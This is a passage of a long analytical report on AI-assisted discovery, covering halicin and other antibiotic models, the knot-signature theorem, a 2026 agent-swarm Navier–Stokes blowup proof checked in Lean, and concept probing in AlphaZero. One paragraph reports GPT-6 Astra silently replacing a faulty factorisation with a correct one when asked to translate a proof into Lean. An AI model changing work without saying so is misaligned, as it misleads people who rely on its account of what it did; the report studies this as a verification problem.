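Here Σh′ is the sum of the neighbouring lists, ⊕ means joining two lists end to end, W is a table of learned weights, and f is a simple fixed function. Halicin, for example, has two five-membered rings joined by a sulphur atom, and one ring carries a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens). After one step, the list for the bond between the nitro group and its ring depends on the nearest bonds in the ring, and after about three steps it also depends on the sulphur atom.

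Stokes and colleagues used five steps, after which the network adds up the lists across the molecule and a final layer turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Five steps may not be enough to cross a large molecule, so the team also supplied 200 standard measurements of the molecule as a whole. They averaged the scores of 20 such networks, each trained on a different random portion of the data. The software is public, but the model is still opaque because its internal lists are up to 1,600 numbers long and none of those numbers has a chemical name, even for the people who trained it.

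The team used the model to score the 6,111 molecules in the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of compounds that researchers have studied as treatments for human diseases. They left out those already in the training set and tested the 99 with the highest scores. Of these, 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing:

hit rate among tested compounds = 51/99 = 51.5%

base rate in the training set = 120/2,335 = 5.1%

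The model's picks therefore worked about ten times as often as molecules from the training set. Only 2 of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules (3.2%) worked.

The tenfold gain is impressive but hard to attribute to the model alone, because the two rates come from different libraries and nobody tested a random sample of the Hub to find its base rate. The Hub also includes marketed drugs, so some of the 51 compounds were probably close relatives of antibiotics in the training set, and a chemist would have picked those anyway.

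The team then looked among the 51 for compounds that were not yet on the market, had low predicted toxicity and differed in structure from the training molecules. They compared structures using Tanimoto similarity, the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number of distinct substructures found in either. If one molecule has 30 substructures, another has 25 and they share 10, the similarity is 10/45, or about 0.22. Halicin met all the criteria. Its similarity to the nearest antibiotic in the training set, metronidazole, was about 0.21. It was only 89th in the model's ranking, so its selection depended as much on the researchers' criteria as on its score.

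Halicin also killed the bacterium that causes tuberculosis and many drug-resistant strains of other species, though not *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The team then ran two very small experiments on mice. In the first, they infected wounds with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics. After a day, untreated wounds held about 100 million bacteria per gram. In five of the six mice treated with a halicin cream, the count was below 1,000, too low to detect. In the second, halicin cleared the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* from all four treated mice within 96 hours, while the antibiotic metronidazole did no better than a dummy treatment.

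### The search of 107 million compounds

The 100 million compounds that Schmidt mentioned at the Council on Foreign Relations belong to a later stage of the project. Halicin came from the Hub's 6,111 compounds, so the size of the later search cannot explain its discovery.

After finding halicin, Stokes and colleagues retrained the model on their new results and scored 107,349,233 molecules from an online database in four days. They chose 23 that had high scores and a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic, and eight of these (35%) inhibited at least one of five bacterial species. In the enlarged training set, 8% of molecules were hits, but those had to inhibit *E. coli*, whereas inhibiting any of the five species counted as a hit for the 23. This round is still better evidence than the first that the model could generalise, because the researchers had excluded molecules similar to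 known antibiotics before testing.

The model's low scores were also useful. In a library of 9,997 compounds aimed at tuberculosis, no molecule scored above about 0.37. The team tested 300 of the compounds, including the 200 with the highest scores, and none stopped *E. coli* from growing.

### Did the model perceive something humans cannot?

Humans created halicin, although *We will be altering human experience* (McWade, 2021), a blogger's account of the same lecture, reports Schmidt as saying that they could not have. Chemists had described the molecule by 2009 under the name SU3327, as a compound that blocks a human enzyme, and researchers had been studying it as a treatment for diabetes. Humans could also have found its antibiotic effect without a model. The team had already tested 2,560 molecules by hand, and testing 6,111 more would have been tedious but feasible.

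The weaker claim in *The Age of AI* is that the model detected something people had missed. This is true at least in the sense that nobody had recognised halicin as a promising antibiotic. To claim more, we would need to know what the model had responded to, and the study did not establish why halicin scored highly.

The network may simply have learned, though, that a nitro group on a five-membered ring often goes with antibacterial activity. The review *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* notes that two existing antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, share this feature with halicin. The training molecule most similar to halicin was nithiamide, a nitro compound used against parasites. A chemist would notice the shared group, but Tanimoto similarity gives such a small group little weight when the molecules otherwise differ. One could test this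 explanation by removing the nitro group from halicin's structure and seeing how far the score falls.

The best evidence that the network had learned something beyond standard chemical descriptions is a comparison with five other models. Four relied on ready-made descriptions of molecules and ranked halicin between 273rd and 1,987th, too low for the team to have tested it. The fifth used message passing without the 200 extra measurements and ranked it 61st. So the learned description probably helped. But halicin is a biased test case, because the researchers chose it from their own model's top 99. The other models might have led to antibiotics that the researchers' model missed.

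### How halicin kills bacteria

The researchers published an account of how halicin works almost two years before Kissinger remarked that they did not know why it worked. They had to find the mechanism by experiment, because the model predicts only whether bacteria will grow. The usual approach is to let bacteria evolve resistance and see which genes have changed, but no *E. coli* had become resistant after 30 days of exposure to halicin.

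The team then measured which genes the bacteria switched on and off. Halicin quickly turned down the genes for swimming, a change that earlier research had linked to a loss of voltage across the cell membrane. Bacteria store energy by pumping protons out across this membrane, as a dam stores energy by holding back water. This stored energy, called the proton motive force, has two parts, the difference in acidity and the difference in electric charge between the inside and outside of the cell.

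Several tests suggested that halicin destroys the difference in acidity. Halicin worked less well in alkaline surroundings. A dye that responds to the charge difference showed that it had grown, which is how cells compensate when the acidity difference collapses. Halicin also weakened the antibiotic tetracycline, which needs the acidity difference to enter the cell, and strengthened the antibiotic kanamycin, which uses the charge difference to enter. Stokes and colleagues suggest that halicin binds iron before it acts on the membrane, but their evidence for this step is weaker.

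*A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, a later paper on antimicrobial natural products, calls halicin's mechanism novel. "Uncommon" would be more accurate, because biologists have known about the proton motive force since the 1960s, and Stokes and colleagues themselves compare halicin to daptomycin, an existing antibiotic.

If halicin did score highly because of its nitro group, the model may have been right for a reason that has little to do with how the drug works. *E. coli* can become resistant to nitrofurantoin by losing two enzymes. When the team deleted the genes for both, halicin worked as well as before. The two drugs may therefore kill bacteria in different ways, even if a network represents them as similar.

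The discovery of halicin gave chemists a useful molecule but no new category. They already knew the class of molecules it belongs to, and biologists already had the concept that explains its effect. The model may group molecules in some unfamiliar way, but nobody has extracted such a grouping from it.

### Models that point to a part of the molecule

One way to find out why a molecule scored highly is to look for the part of it responsible for the score. Felix Wong and colleagues, from the same MIT laboratory as the halicin team, included this step in their search for antibiotics, published in Nature in December 2023. They tested 39,312 compounds for antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells, and trained networks on the results to score 12,076,365 more. A search program then trimmed the high-scoring molecules piece by piece, looking for a small fragment, which they call a rationale,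 that would still score highly on its own.

The researchers grouped molecules that shared a rationale into possible families and tested 283 compounds. Compounds that stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* were more common in these families than elsewhere. One family worked against MRSA, the drug-resistant form of the bacterium, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

Here people did learn a grouping from a model. Without the model, a chemist can draw the shared fragment, recognise it in an unfamiliar molecule and make variants of it. If no earlier antibiotic contains the fragment, the family meets the definition of a novel concept. It is a modest one, since chemists have long sorted antibiotics into structural families such as the penicillins, and this adds one more. But the model identified the family's defining fragment through its scores, whereas people had to find the β-flower themselves among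 AlphaFold's structures.

The review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* takes the study as proof that models for drug discovery can be interpretable. That is true in a limited sense, because a rationale shows which part of a molecule accounts for the score but not why that part harms bacteria. Wong and colleagues needed further laboratory work to find out. In the Broad Institute's announcement *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the new compounds also dissipate the proton motive force. The same announcement says that halicin affects only Gram-negative bacteria, which have thin cell walls. That cannot be right, because halicin cleared *C. difficile*, a Gram-positive species, from mice.

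### Designing molecules nobody has made

A model that scores existing molecules can only find what is already in a library. The largest computer libraries hold about 10¹¹ compounds, but chemists estimate that there could be 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI to invent new molecules. The work comes from the same laboratory, led by James Collins.

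Two kinds of generator produced more than 36 million candidate molecules. A genetic algorithm adds, swaps or deletes pieces of a starting molecule and keeps the highest-scoring versions for the next round. A variational autoencoder learns to compress molecules into lists of numbers and rebuild them, so it can turn a random list into a new molecule. The generators either built on a promising fragment or worked without one. Neural networks like the one used to find halicin scored the results.

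Making the molecules was much harder than generating them. For gonorrhoea, the team shortlisted 80 designs, tried to have 27 made and obtained two, one of which, NG1, worked. For *S. aureus*, they obtained 22 molecules designed without a starting fragment. Six worked, and DN1 was the best. In total, Krishnan and colleagues report seven successes among 24 molecules, a hit rate of 29%.

That total leaves out another attempt described in the same paper. The team had found a second fragment that looked promising against *S. aureus*, but none of the five designs they chose from it could be made at a reasonable cost. They trimmed the fragment to make the chemistry easier and had 16 new designs made. Only one had any effect, and only at the highest concentration tested. Including these 16 designs makes the hit rate 8 in 40, or 20%. But 6 of 12 purchasable molecules that contained the whole fragment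 worked, which suggests that the scoring model had detected a real link between the fragment and antibacterial activity.

Researchers needed experiments to find out how NG1 works, as they did with halicin. They exposed the proteins of the gonorrhoea bacterium to NG1 and looked for any that became unstable. The strongest effect was on LptA, which helps carry material to the cell's outer membrane. Other scientists had already proposed LptA as a target for antibiotics, so the idea of targeting it came from people, but NG1 could become the first drug to do so.

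Other groups are doing similar work. In September 2025, a Munich group described another system in *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* (Köllen, Schuh and colleagues, 2025).

### How far the compounds are from patients

Published tests of halicin, Wong's compounds, NG1 and DN1 have gone no further than mice. NG1 cut the number of gonorrhoea bacteria in infected mice about a thousandfold, and DN1 cut MRSA in skin wounds about tenfold. None appears to have entered a clinical trial, although halicin's antibiotic effect has been public since February 2020.

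GARDP (2026), a non-profit partnership that develops antibiotics, estimates that a compound at the earliest stage of research has a one or two in 10,000 chance of becoming a medicine, and that the chance rises to about one in ten once it enters its first human trials. The odds for a compound that works in mice are somewhere between the two.

Zosurabalpin, an antibiotic from the Swiss company Roche, was found in a conventional screen of nearly 45,000 compounds and has got further in development than halicin. According to CIDRAP's *Roche to launch phase 3 trial for new antibiotic targeting Acinetobacter baumannii*, Roche planned to start a trial in about 400 patients in late 2025 or early 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since academic laboratories cannot pay for trials on that scale and companies have little financial reason to develop new antibiotics. A model that picks better molecules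 to test does not solve this lack of funding.

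## Mathematics: from machine-guided conjectures to the Navier–Stokes proof

The halicin team needed laboratory tests to learn whether their molecule worked, and success in mice still doesn't guarantee success in people. Mathematicians have a stricter test, because a correct proof settles a claim for good, whether the idea came from a lucky guess or a neural network. This makes opaque machines easier to tolerate in mathematics than almost anywhere else. But mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why, and this bothers them more than it would bother most scientists.

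In 2021 a group of mathematicians got a hint from a neural network and did the rest of the work themselves. In September 2026 a system at OpenAI produced an entire proof, and mathematicians then had to work out what it contained.

### A hint about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled shoelace with its ends glued together. To tell knots apart, mathematicians use invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a drawing of the knot. Others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, which for most knots is measured in a natural curved geometry called hyperbolic. The two kinds come from very different parts of mathematics.

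Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered relationship between a knot's geometry and its signature. They collected the invariants of many knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. If the two were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance, but it was right about 78% of the time.

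The team then used attribution, a way to find which inputs matter most to a prediction. They measured how much a small change in each input affected the network's error. Three inputs stood out, and a second network given only those three did almost as well as the first.

All three describe a thin tube around the knot. If one cuts the tube's surface open and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, μ, corresponds to going once around the string, and the other, λ, to going once along it. Mathematicians write these sides as complex numbers, and the three inputs were λ and the two parts of μ. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

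slope = real part of (λ/μ)

For example, if λ is 8 and μ is 1 + i, then λ/μ is 4 − 4i and the slope is 4. The slope also has a geometric meaning. If you draw a loop around the string and walk away from the loop at right angles, along the tube, until you meet it again, you will have gone once along the knot, minus some number of turns around the string. That number is the slope.

The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature, σ. The team's first conjecture was that the gap between them could grow only in step with the knot's volume:

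|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that work for every hyperbolic knot. The conjecture agreed with several large datasets, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed special knots that violated it, and then added another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow passage. With this they could state and prove a theorem:

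|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The natural slope fits this report's definition of a novel concept. Knot theorists had not used it before, and anyone can now calculate it for a new knot without the network. But people formed the concept. They used the network to identify which three numbers to look at, then worked out how to combine them. The network may have contained something like the slope, but they did not need to know whether it did.

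### Why the network's opacity did no harm

Duede, whose doubts about relying on deep learning came up in connection with AlphaFold, uses the knot theorem to argue that opacity is often harmless. The argument rests on the distinction between discovery and justification. If scientists present a network's output as a finding, they need reasons to believe it, and opacity hides those reasons. If they only use the output to decide what to investigate next, it only has to be promising enough to be worth their time. The network's 78% accuracy was plenty for that. The theorem's proof does not refer to the network and would be just as valid if the network had been faulty.

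Duede argues that the network's opacity did not matter, even though attribution could be seen as a way of looking inside it. In Duede's view, attribution was applied only to the inputs, which were never hidden, and the team could have found the same three inputs by trying one combination after another, though this would have taken longer. Duede's other example, from earthquake science, does not involve attribution. A network gave geophysicists reason to bring known physical quantities into their theory, and they could then justify the revised theory without the network.

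I think this is right about the knot theorem, and it also explains why nobody needed to understand the halicin model before testing its molecules. But it leaves out the work that bad hints create. It is hard to tell which of an opaque model's suggestions will fail, and the team had to do real mathematics to discover that their first conjecture was wrong.

Duede also assumes that people supply the justification. In the knot case, the mathematicians gained understanding by doing so, because they could not write the proof without working out how the geometry constrains the signature. Duede therefore needed to distinguish only discovery from justification, but the Navier–Stokes proof requires distinguishing understanding from both.

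### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. With the density and viscosity set to 1, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + Δu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point. The left side is the acceleration of a bit of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure p, the friction between neighbouring bits of fluid, and any outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed.

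Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A real fluid consists of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, a singularity has no immediate practical consequences. It would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid.

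The official problem, written by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, offers four statements and asks for a proof of any one:

- A and B say that without an outside force the flow always stays smooth. A concerns infinite space, and B a space that repeats itself like wallpaper.
- C and D say that in those same two spaces there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever.

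OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite although its total energy stays finite. The smoothness of the force matters because an infinitely strong force could drive almost any fluid to infinite speed.

The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* said that the prize specifies the version without a force, but C and D both allow one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, more accurately says that most people mean the unforced version when they refer to the Navier–Stokes problem. That version is still open, since a blowup with a force does not establish what happens without one. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

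### Ten thousand agents and 166 pages

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems. They ran it as many agents, which were copies of the model that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored version of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each problem.

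A group of about 100 agents first took around 50 hours to prove a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. So people steered the search, although OpenAI does not credit them with any of the mathematics.

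The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes one at a time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at $6–10 million, based on the price of OpenAI's best public model.

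Reading all that text without a break would take more than 700 years, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The search is therefore essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, and the secrecy of the model makes it more opaque. But the agents produced a 166-page manuscript that people can read and a version of the proof that a computer can check.

### What Lean checked

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A user states the theorem precisely and writes the proof as a series of steps, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship public model, took another 17 hours to write the Lean version.

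NPR quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying that the code compiled as expected and that the community seems to agree the result is correct. In September, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* counted the result as neither confirmed nor refuted, because the first papers to discuss it had taken the theorem as stated without checking the proof.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. If somebody had defined "smooth" slightly wrongly, Lean could have verified a different and much easier theorem. People also have to check that the code adds no extra axioms and does not use "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip a step. These checks are far less work than reading the whole proof.

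Even a perfect Lean proof doesn't show that the 166-page manuscript is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was valid, but the argument Astra had been asked to translate was wrong.

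Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's manuscript and code differ. In one lemma, controlling a solution takes four more derivatives of the input than of the output in the manuscript, but five more in the Lean version. In another place, the code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. They do not claim that the manuscript is wrong in either place. The extra derivative is presumably harmless, since a smooth function has derivatives of every order.

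They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about the general problem and has little bearing on one particular paper, which experts can compare with its code line by line. The mismatches worry me more, because people can trust the theorem because of the code, but they would have to learn from the manuscript, which Lean did not check.

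### A proof that taught little at first

Mathematicians who tried to read the manuscript soon found it hard to understand. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano said that "the paper is not written for humans" and, for the time being, didn't teach them much. It does not distinguish important parts from routine ones or show how one idea leads to another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

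In August, before the result came out, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained that current AI tools were "very opaque about their process", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He said mathematicians could once leave out how they had reached a result, but that this stopped working when machines could produce results without a visible process. Without an account of how it was reached, a result is unlikely to get into the textbooks, where engineers and physicists might find it.

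After the announcement he wrote that "the flag is captured", but that lessons, insights, collaborations and new targets were lost (The Straits Times, *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, 2026). In *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026), he compares AI to a machine that lifts weights for you at the gym. The comparison fits the person who would otherwise have solved the problem better than it fits readers, who can still learn from working through a machine's proof if it is written so that they can follow it.

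On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a joint declaration, given in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It argues that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real aim of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new insights. Other mathematicians then simplified these insights over years of talks and discussion until students could learn them. AI companies treat the same problems as benchmarks. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers, announced hastily and without proper credit to earlier work, could destroy the conditions that new ideas need.

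The Navier–Stokes proof reverses the situation that Duede described, in which the machine supplied a hint in 2021 and people gained understanding as they worked out the justification. In 2026 the machine supplied both the idea and the justification, but the understanding was missing. This does not refute Duede, because the opacity of the agents' search is no reason to doubt the theorem. But it shows that a theorem can be securely justified without the understanding that many mathematicians most want from a proof.

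More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, explained on his blog why he had not. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that human proofs can also exceed what any one person can absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages. He adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that a group of them can interpret a machine's proof afterwards. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics. But he notes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, so he finds it odd to blame machines for being good at producing them.

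### What rewriting has supplied so far

Nguyen's prediction was easy to test, and mathematicians began testing it almost at once. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, began a "readable and accessible account" of OpenAI's proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and completed the account in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). They claim no original mathematics.

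Their starting point is a vortex that shrinks and stretches like spaghetti as it spins faster. If the blowup happens at time 1, the highest speed just before it is at least

c / (1 − t)^((1 + δ)/2)

where c is a constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this lower limit on the speed grows slightly more than tenfold.

The vortex alone does not satisfy the equations. Substituting it into them leaves an extra term, which also becomes infinite. Treating this term as an outside force would make the proof fail, because the force would not be smooth.

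The solution is to add small, rapid ripples, which Lei and Ren call pulses, to the flow. The velocity is multiplied by itself in the term (u·∇)u, so a ripple can have an average effect even if its own average is zero. A wave a × cos θ is negative as often as it is positive, so it averages zero, but its square averages a²/2. The ripples therefore carry momentum on average, and with the right size and direction, this momentum can cancel the dangerous part of the leftover.

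In the vortex, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid makes each ripple grow before viscosity damps it. As a result, the ripples can carry momentum only in directions within a certain cone, and the vortex has to be designed so that the cancellation it needs lies inside that cone. Each round of corrections leaves a smaller error. The final error fades so quickly as the vortex shrinks that it can serve as a smooth outside force.

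This already goes well beyond knowing that the theorem is true. Lei and Ren also simplified the proof. They cancel the complete leftover of the vortex with the first ripples, whereas OpenAI's manuscript used only the leading part of the leftover, and they recalculate the pressure once per round instead of several times. They must have understood a fair amount of the proof to simplify it and keep it valid.

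NPR's headline was therefore right to include "so far". The rewritten proof is still long, with more than 100 pages in Part II alone. Applying its mechanism to a different problem would be better evidence of understanding than any exposition, but it is too early to say whether anyone can do so.

Rewriting a machine's proof can also require new mathematics. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first produced an overly complicated proof of a related result about fluid in porous material. They added many ideas of their own while simplifying it. Some of the understanding in the final paper may therefore not have been in Claude's proof.

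### Whose idea was it?

Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working towards the same goal with AI tools, including OpenAI's. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blowup with a smooth force for several simpler equations, including Euler's. They had wanted more time to make the papers readable, but word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

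According to NPR, Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. He also believes that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies using their work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler result and says its own proofs differ significantly from theirs.

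Outsiders can't settle this, because the evidence is in OpenAI's records. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work. Secrecy is at least as much of a problem here as the model's scale.

The debt to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain, is easier to trace. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work, and that Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. The pair had developed a way to build blowups from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force.

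But OpenAI's proof doesn't seem to be a simple extension of theirs. Lei and Ren note that the earlier constructions amplify finer and finer layers, each using the flow built so far, whereas OpenAI's ripples supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. They also trace the proof's ingredients to other human work, such as studies of short waves in fluids and a technique called convex integration, which uses oscillations to produce a chosen average effect. So the proof appears to combine known methods in a new way. This partly supports OpenAI's statement that the proofs differ, but it cannot show what the agents or their model had learned from.

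### Has AI had a new mathematical idea?

Mohammed Abouzaid, of Stanford, told The Straits Times that AI has not yet made the leaps of creativity that involve "creating new mathematics". The best candidate for a new concept in the Navier–Stokes proof is probably the cone, which describes the momentum that ripples can supply when the surrounding flow governs their growth. Lei and Ren can state it clearly and use it in their own version of the proof. But its ingredients were familiar, and I hesitate to call it novel until somebody applies it to another flow.

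The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports Gowers's view that almost all of the best-known results from language models are counterexamples, single constructions that show a general claim to be false. One is a non-sofic group, which finite groups cannot approximate in a certain way. Whether such a group existed was a major open question. Gowers finds these results extraordinarily impressive and adds that models can also prove difficult general statements. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the pattern because it constructs one flow that breaks down. A counterexample can be completely convincing but reveal little about other cases, whereas the knot theorem relates the slope and signature of every hyperbolic knot.

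An earlier system came closer to giving people an idea. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators described FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs that construct mathematical objects and a second program keeps the best ones. While reading one of the generated programs, the researchers noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They used it to narrow their search and improved a bound in the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a grid without any three lying on a line. They could spot the symmetry because the generated program was only a few lines long.

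A 166-page proof is much harder to search for ideas. OpenAI is preparing to release more results from an internal model, and somebody will have to find any new concepts they contain. Lei and Ren needed two long papers to explain one proof. OpenAI has set up an independent group of mathematicians to help it review and share such results, but according to NPR, the group will have no say in how fast the company produces them.

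## Chess: concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Researchers have searched for new chess ideas among the numbers computed by the program AlphaZero, one of the examples in *The Age of AI*, and then tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them. Anyone looking for a new idea in the Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, has to read the text.

Chess suits this kind of test because players have recorded what they know about the game for centuries, so researchers can compare a concept with a large body of human knowledge. Programs have also been stronger than any human for about two decades, so their play may well contain something that people have missed.

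### How AlphaZero learned to play

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice on strategy. It has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and computes

(p, v) = f(position)

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

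The search looks ahead by trying many continuations. It concentrates on moves that have a high probability in p or have led to good positions so far. Suppose p gives a natural knight move 40% and a queen sacrifice 2%. At first, the search mostly tries the knight move. But if the few lines it tries after the sacrifice keep reaching positions with a high v, it tries more of them, and the sacrifice may become the most visited move and the one AlphaZero plays.

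AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself. Training then adjusts the weights to move p closer to the search's move probabilities and v closer to the game's result. In similar positions, the network then gives the sacrifice a probability above 2%. As the network improves, so does the search, which provides better examples for further training.

People can read every move AlphaZero plays and every line it examined. But they cannot follow how the network arrives at its move probabilities, p, and its evaluation of the position, v, since some of its layers compute 16,384 numbers for each position. This makes AlphaZero opaque even to its developers. Outsiders also face secrecy, because DeepMind has not released the code or the weights.

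### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the network had learned concepts that chess players already use. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They took many of the concepts they looked for from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written formulas for things like king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

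For each concept and each layer, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. They chose the weights so that the sum matched the concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing AlphaZero, and then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If the probe also predicts the concept's value in new positions, its weights define a direction in the activations that correlates with the concept.

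The probes did badly at the start of the network's training, but for many concepts their accuracy rose steeply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network also came to value the pieces roughly as chess books do, with a queen worth more than a rook, although nobody had programmed those values in. So a system that learns chess without human instruction may still develop some of the concepts that people use.

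However, a probe can find a concept that plays no part in the network's choice of move, and it can find only concepts that researchers thought to look for. The probes' accuracy mostly stopped rising about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select the move or compute something that isn't on their list of concepts. They also used a method that needs no list, but it left most of the patterns it found in the later layers unexplained.

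The network also learns different things in different training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, one trained copy gave a knight move a probability of 93% and another gave it less than 6%. Many experts consider this move and the main alternative equally good. A concept found in one copy of AlphaZero might therefore be missing from another.

### A vector that separates good lines from bad ones

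In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that nobody had already listed. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player or program can pass to another to help it solve new problems. A revised version of the paper appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

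They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, so it should score about 61% against the weaker one. It had presumably learned something late in training that accounted for the different choices.

For each position, the researchers paired the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with a line that the search had examined and rated clearly worse. They left out pairs with nearly equal ratings, since the choice between those could be arbitrary. They assumed that the better line had more of some concept, such as active pieces, or less of it if the concept was a danger.

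They then ran both lines through the network and recorded the activations at each step t, z⁺ for the better line and z⁻ for the worse one. The concept is a vector v that solves the following problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

Here v · z means multiplying each number in v by the matching number in z and adding up the products. (This v is unrelated to the expected result above.) The condition requires the better line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. Minimising the sum drives most of the numbers in v to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The problem is convex, which means that any solution at least as good as those near it is also the best overall. To reduce noise, Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branch off at later moves.

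Taken literally, a vector of zeros satisfies the condition, so in practice the better line has to win by some margin. Imagine a network with only two activations and a required margin of 1:

| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
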